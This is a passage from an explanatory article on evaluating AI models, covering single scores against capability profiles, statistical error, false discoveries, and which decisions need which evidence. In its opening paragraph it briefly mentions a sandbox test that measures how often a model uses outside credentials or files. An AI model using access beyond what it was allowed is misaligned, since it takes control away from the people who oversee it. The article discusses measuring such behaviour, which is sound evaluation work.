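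It would also be useful to check whether safety scores rank a real agent above one that does nothing. In Anthropic's sandbox test, which records how often a model uses outside credentials or files, an idle model would get a perfect 0%. A low rate is therefore more informative next to a measure of how much useful work the model did. Passing this check is only a minimum, because a measure can pass and still reward the wrong things.

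#### What an application profile costs

Grynets and colleagues estimate that a careful evaluation costs two to three times as much as a naive one, mainly because they repeat runs and test a version without the component they are studying. They report a difference only if it is larger than the variation among repeated runs of the two versions combined. A gain of 18.7 percentage points failed this test because the repeats varied by 20.3 points, while a gain of 17.4 points on another measure passed because the repeats varied by 12.3. The rule is strict enough to miss many real differences.

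The results are also narrow. A profile for database translation is of little use to a hospital, and a company with ten applications may need ten profiles. Each one needs updating when a new model comes out.

### The statistical cost of splitting a score

Any profile divides the evidence among more numbers, which makes each number less certain. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

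√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 questions and a score of 50%, this is 1.6 percentage points. If the tester divides the same questions into twenty groups of 50, the standard error in each group is about 7 points:

| How the tester divides 1,000 questions | Standard error of each score | Gap between two models that would be unlikely by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
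| Five groups of 200 | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |
| Twenty groups of 50 | 7.1 points | 19.6 points |

The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent, so the gaps shrink somewhat if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, groups of 50 are far too small to detect typical differences. BenchHub, which used almost 33,000 questions, found a median gap of about 5 points between the skills of models with similar totals.

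More groups also mean more false discoveries. Suppose two models are equally good at everything, and a reader checks each group for a score gap that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. With twenty independent groups, the chance of finding at least one such gap is 64%, so a developer who wants to advertise a strength can usually find something to cite.

Reducing the standard error in all twenty groups to 1.6 points would take 20,000 questions. The rating method of Zhou and colleagues reduces the number of questions needed by using one question for several abilities, but not every question can be used for every ability. Their estimate of Llama's knowledge of natural sciences used 3,785 of the 16,108 questions, because each of the remaining questions had a higher level on some other scale.

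### Choosing the axes and making a choice

Someone has to choose which scores a profile includes. Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, and Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains in their definition of AGI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its own scales in 2025, and experts assign the levels. Google DeepMind proposed another division in March 2026.

The ADeLe Team found that the choice of scales matters less if researchers then test which ones predict a model's results. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues report that six of their scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. A tester interested only in prediction could therefore use a much shorter profile. The other scales may still be useful for explaining failures or detecting differences that future models will have.

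A profile also leaves readers to decide what matters more when one model is better at coding and another at writing, a choice that a total makes automatically. Grynets and colleagues first exclude models that miss a minimum requirement, then any model that another one equals or beats on every measure and clearly beats on at least one. This avoids setting weights, but it may leave many candidates. If ten models' results on different measures were unrelated, about three models would remain with two measures, five with three measures and eight with five measures. Models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so usually fewer would remain.

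Readers who find a profile of scores inconvenient often average it, which brings back the arbitrary weights. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged their own ten-domain profile into one percentage. A profile is less likely to be averaged if its makers publish it with a question it can be used to answer, such as which models meet the minimum for a particular job.

### Which decisions need more than one number?

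How much detail is worth paying for depends on the decision:

| Decision | Evidence that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Which models to try first | One broad score |
| Whether this year's best models are better than last year's | One broad score from overlapping tests |
| Which of two leading models to use for programming | Scores for programming, then a trial on the buyer's own code |
| Which model should handle each incoming request | A profile that predicts success on individual requests |
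| Whether a model can work without anyone checking it | Direct evaluation, with serious failures counted separately |

A broad score works well for making a shortlist, where a mistake does little harm because the next step will probably reveal it. It also works well when the models differ greatly in general ability, but not for choosing between leading models released in the same month, as Epoch AI's work tests showed.

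When a model works unchecked, no later step catches its mistakes. A profile made from test questions can rule out a model that lacks a necessary ability, but it can't establish that a model will do the whole job. A company might learn more from 100 of its own tasks, with a standard error of about 5 points, than from 1,000 exam questions with a standard error of 1.6, because its own tasks measure the work it wants done. Even 100 flawless tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, so if one failure could do great harm, the company would still need someone to check the work.
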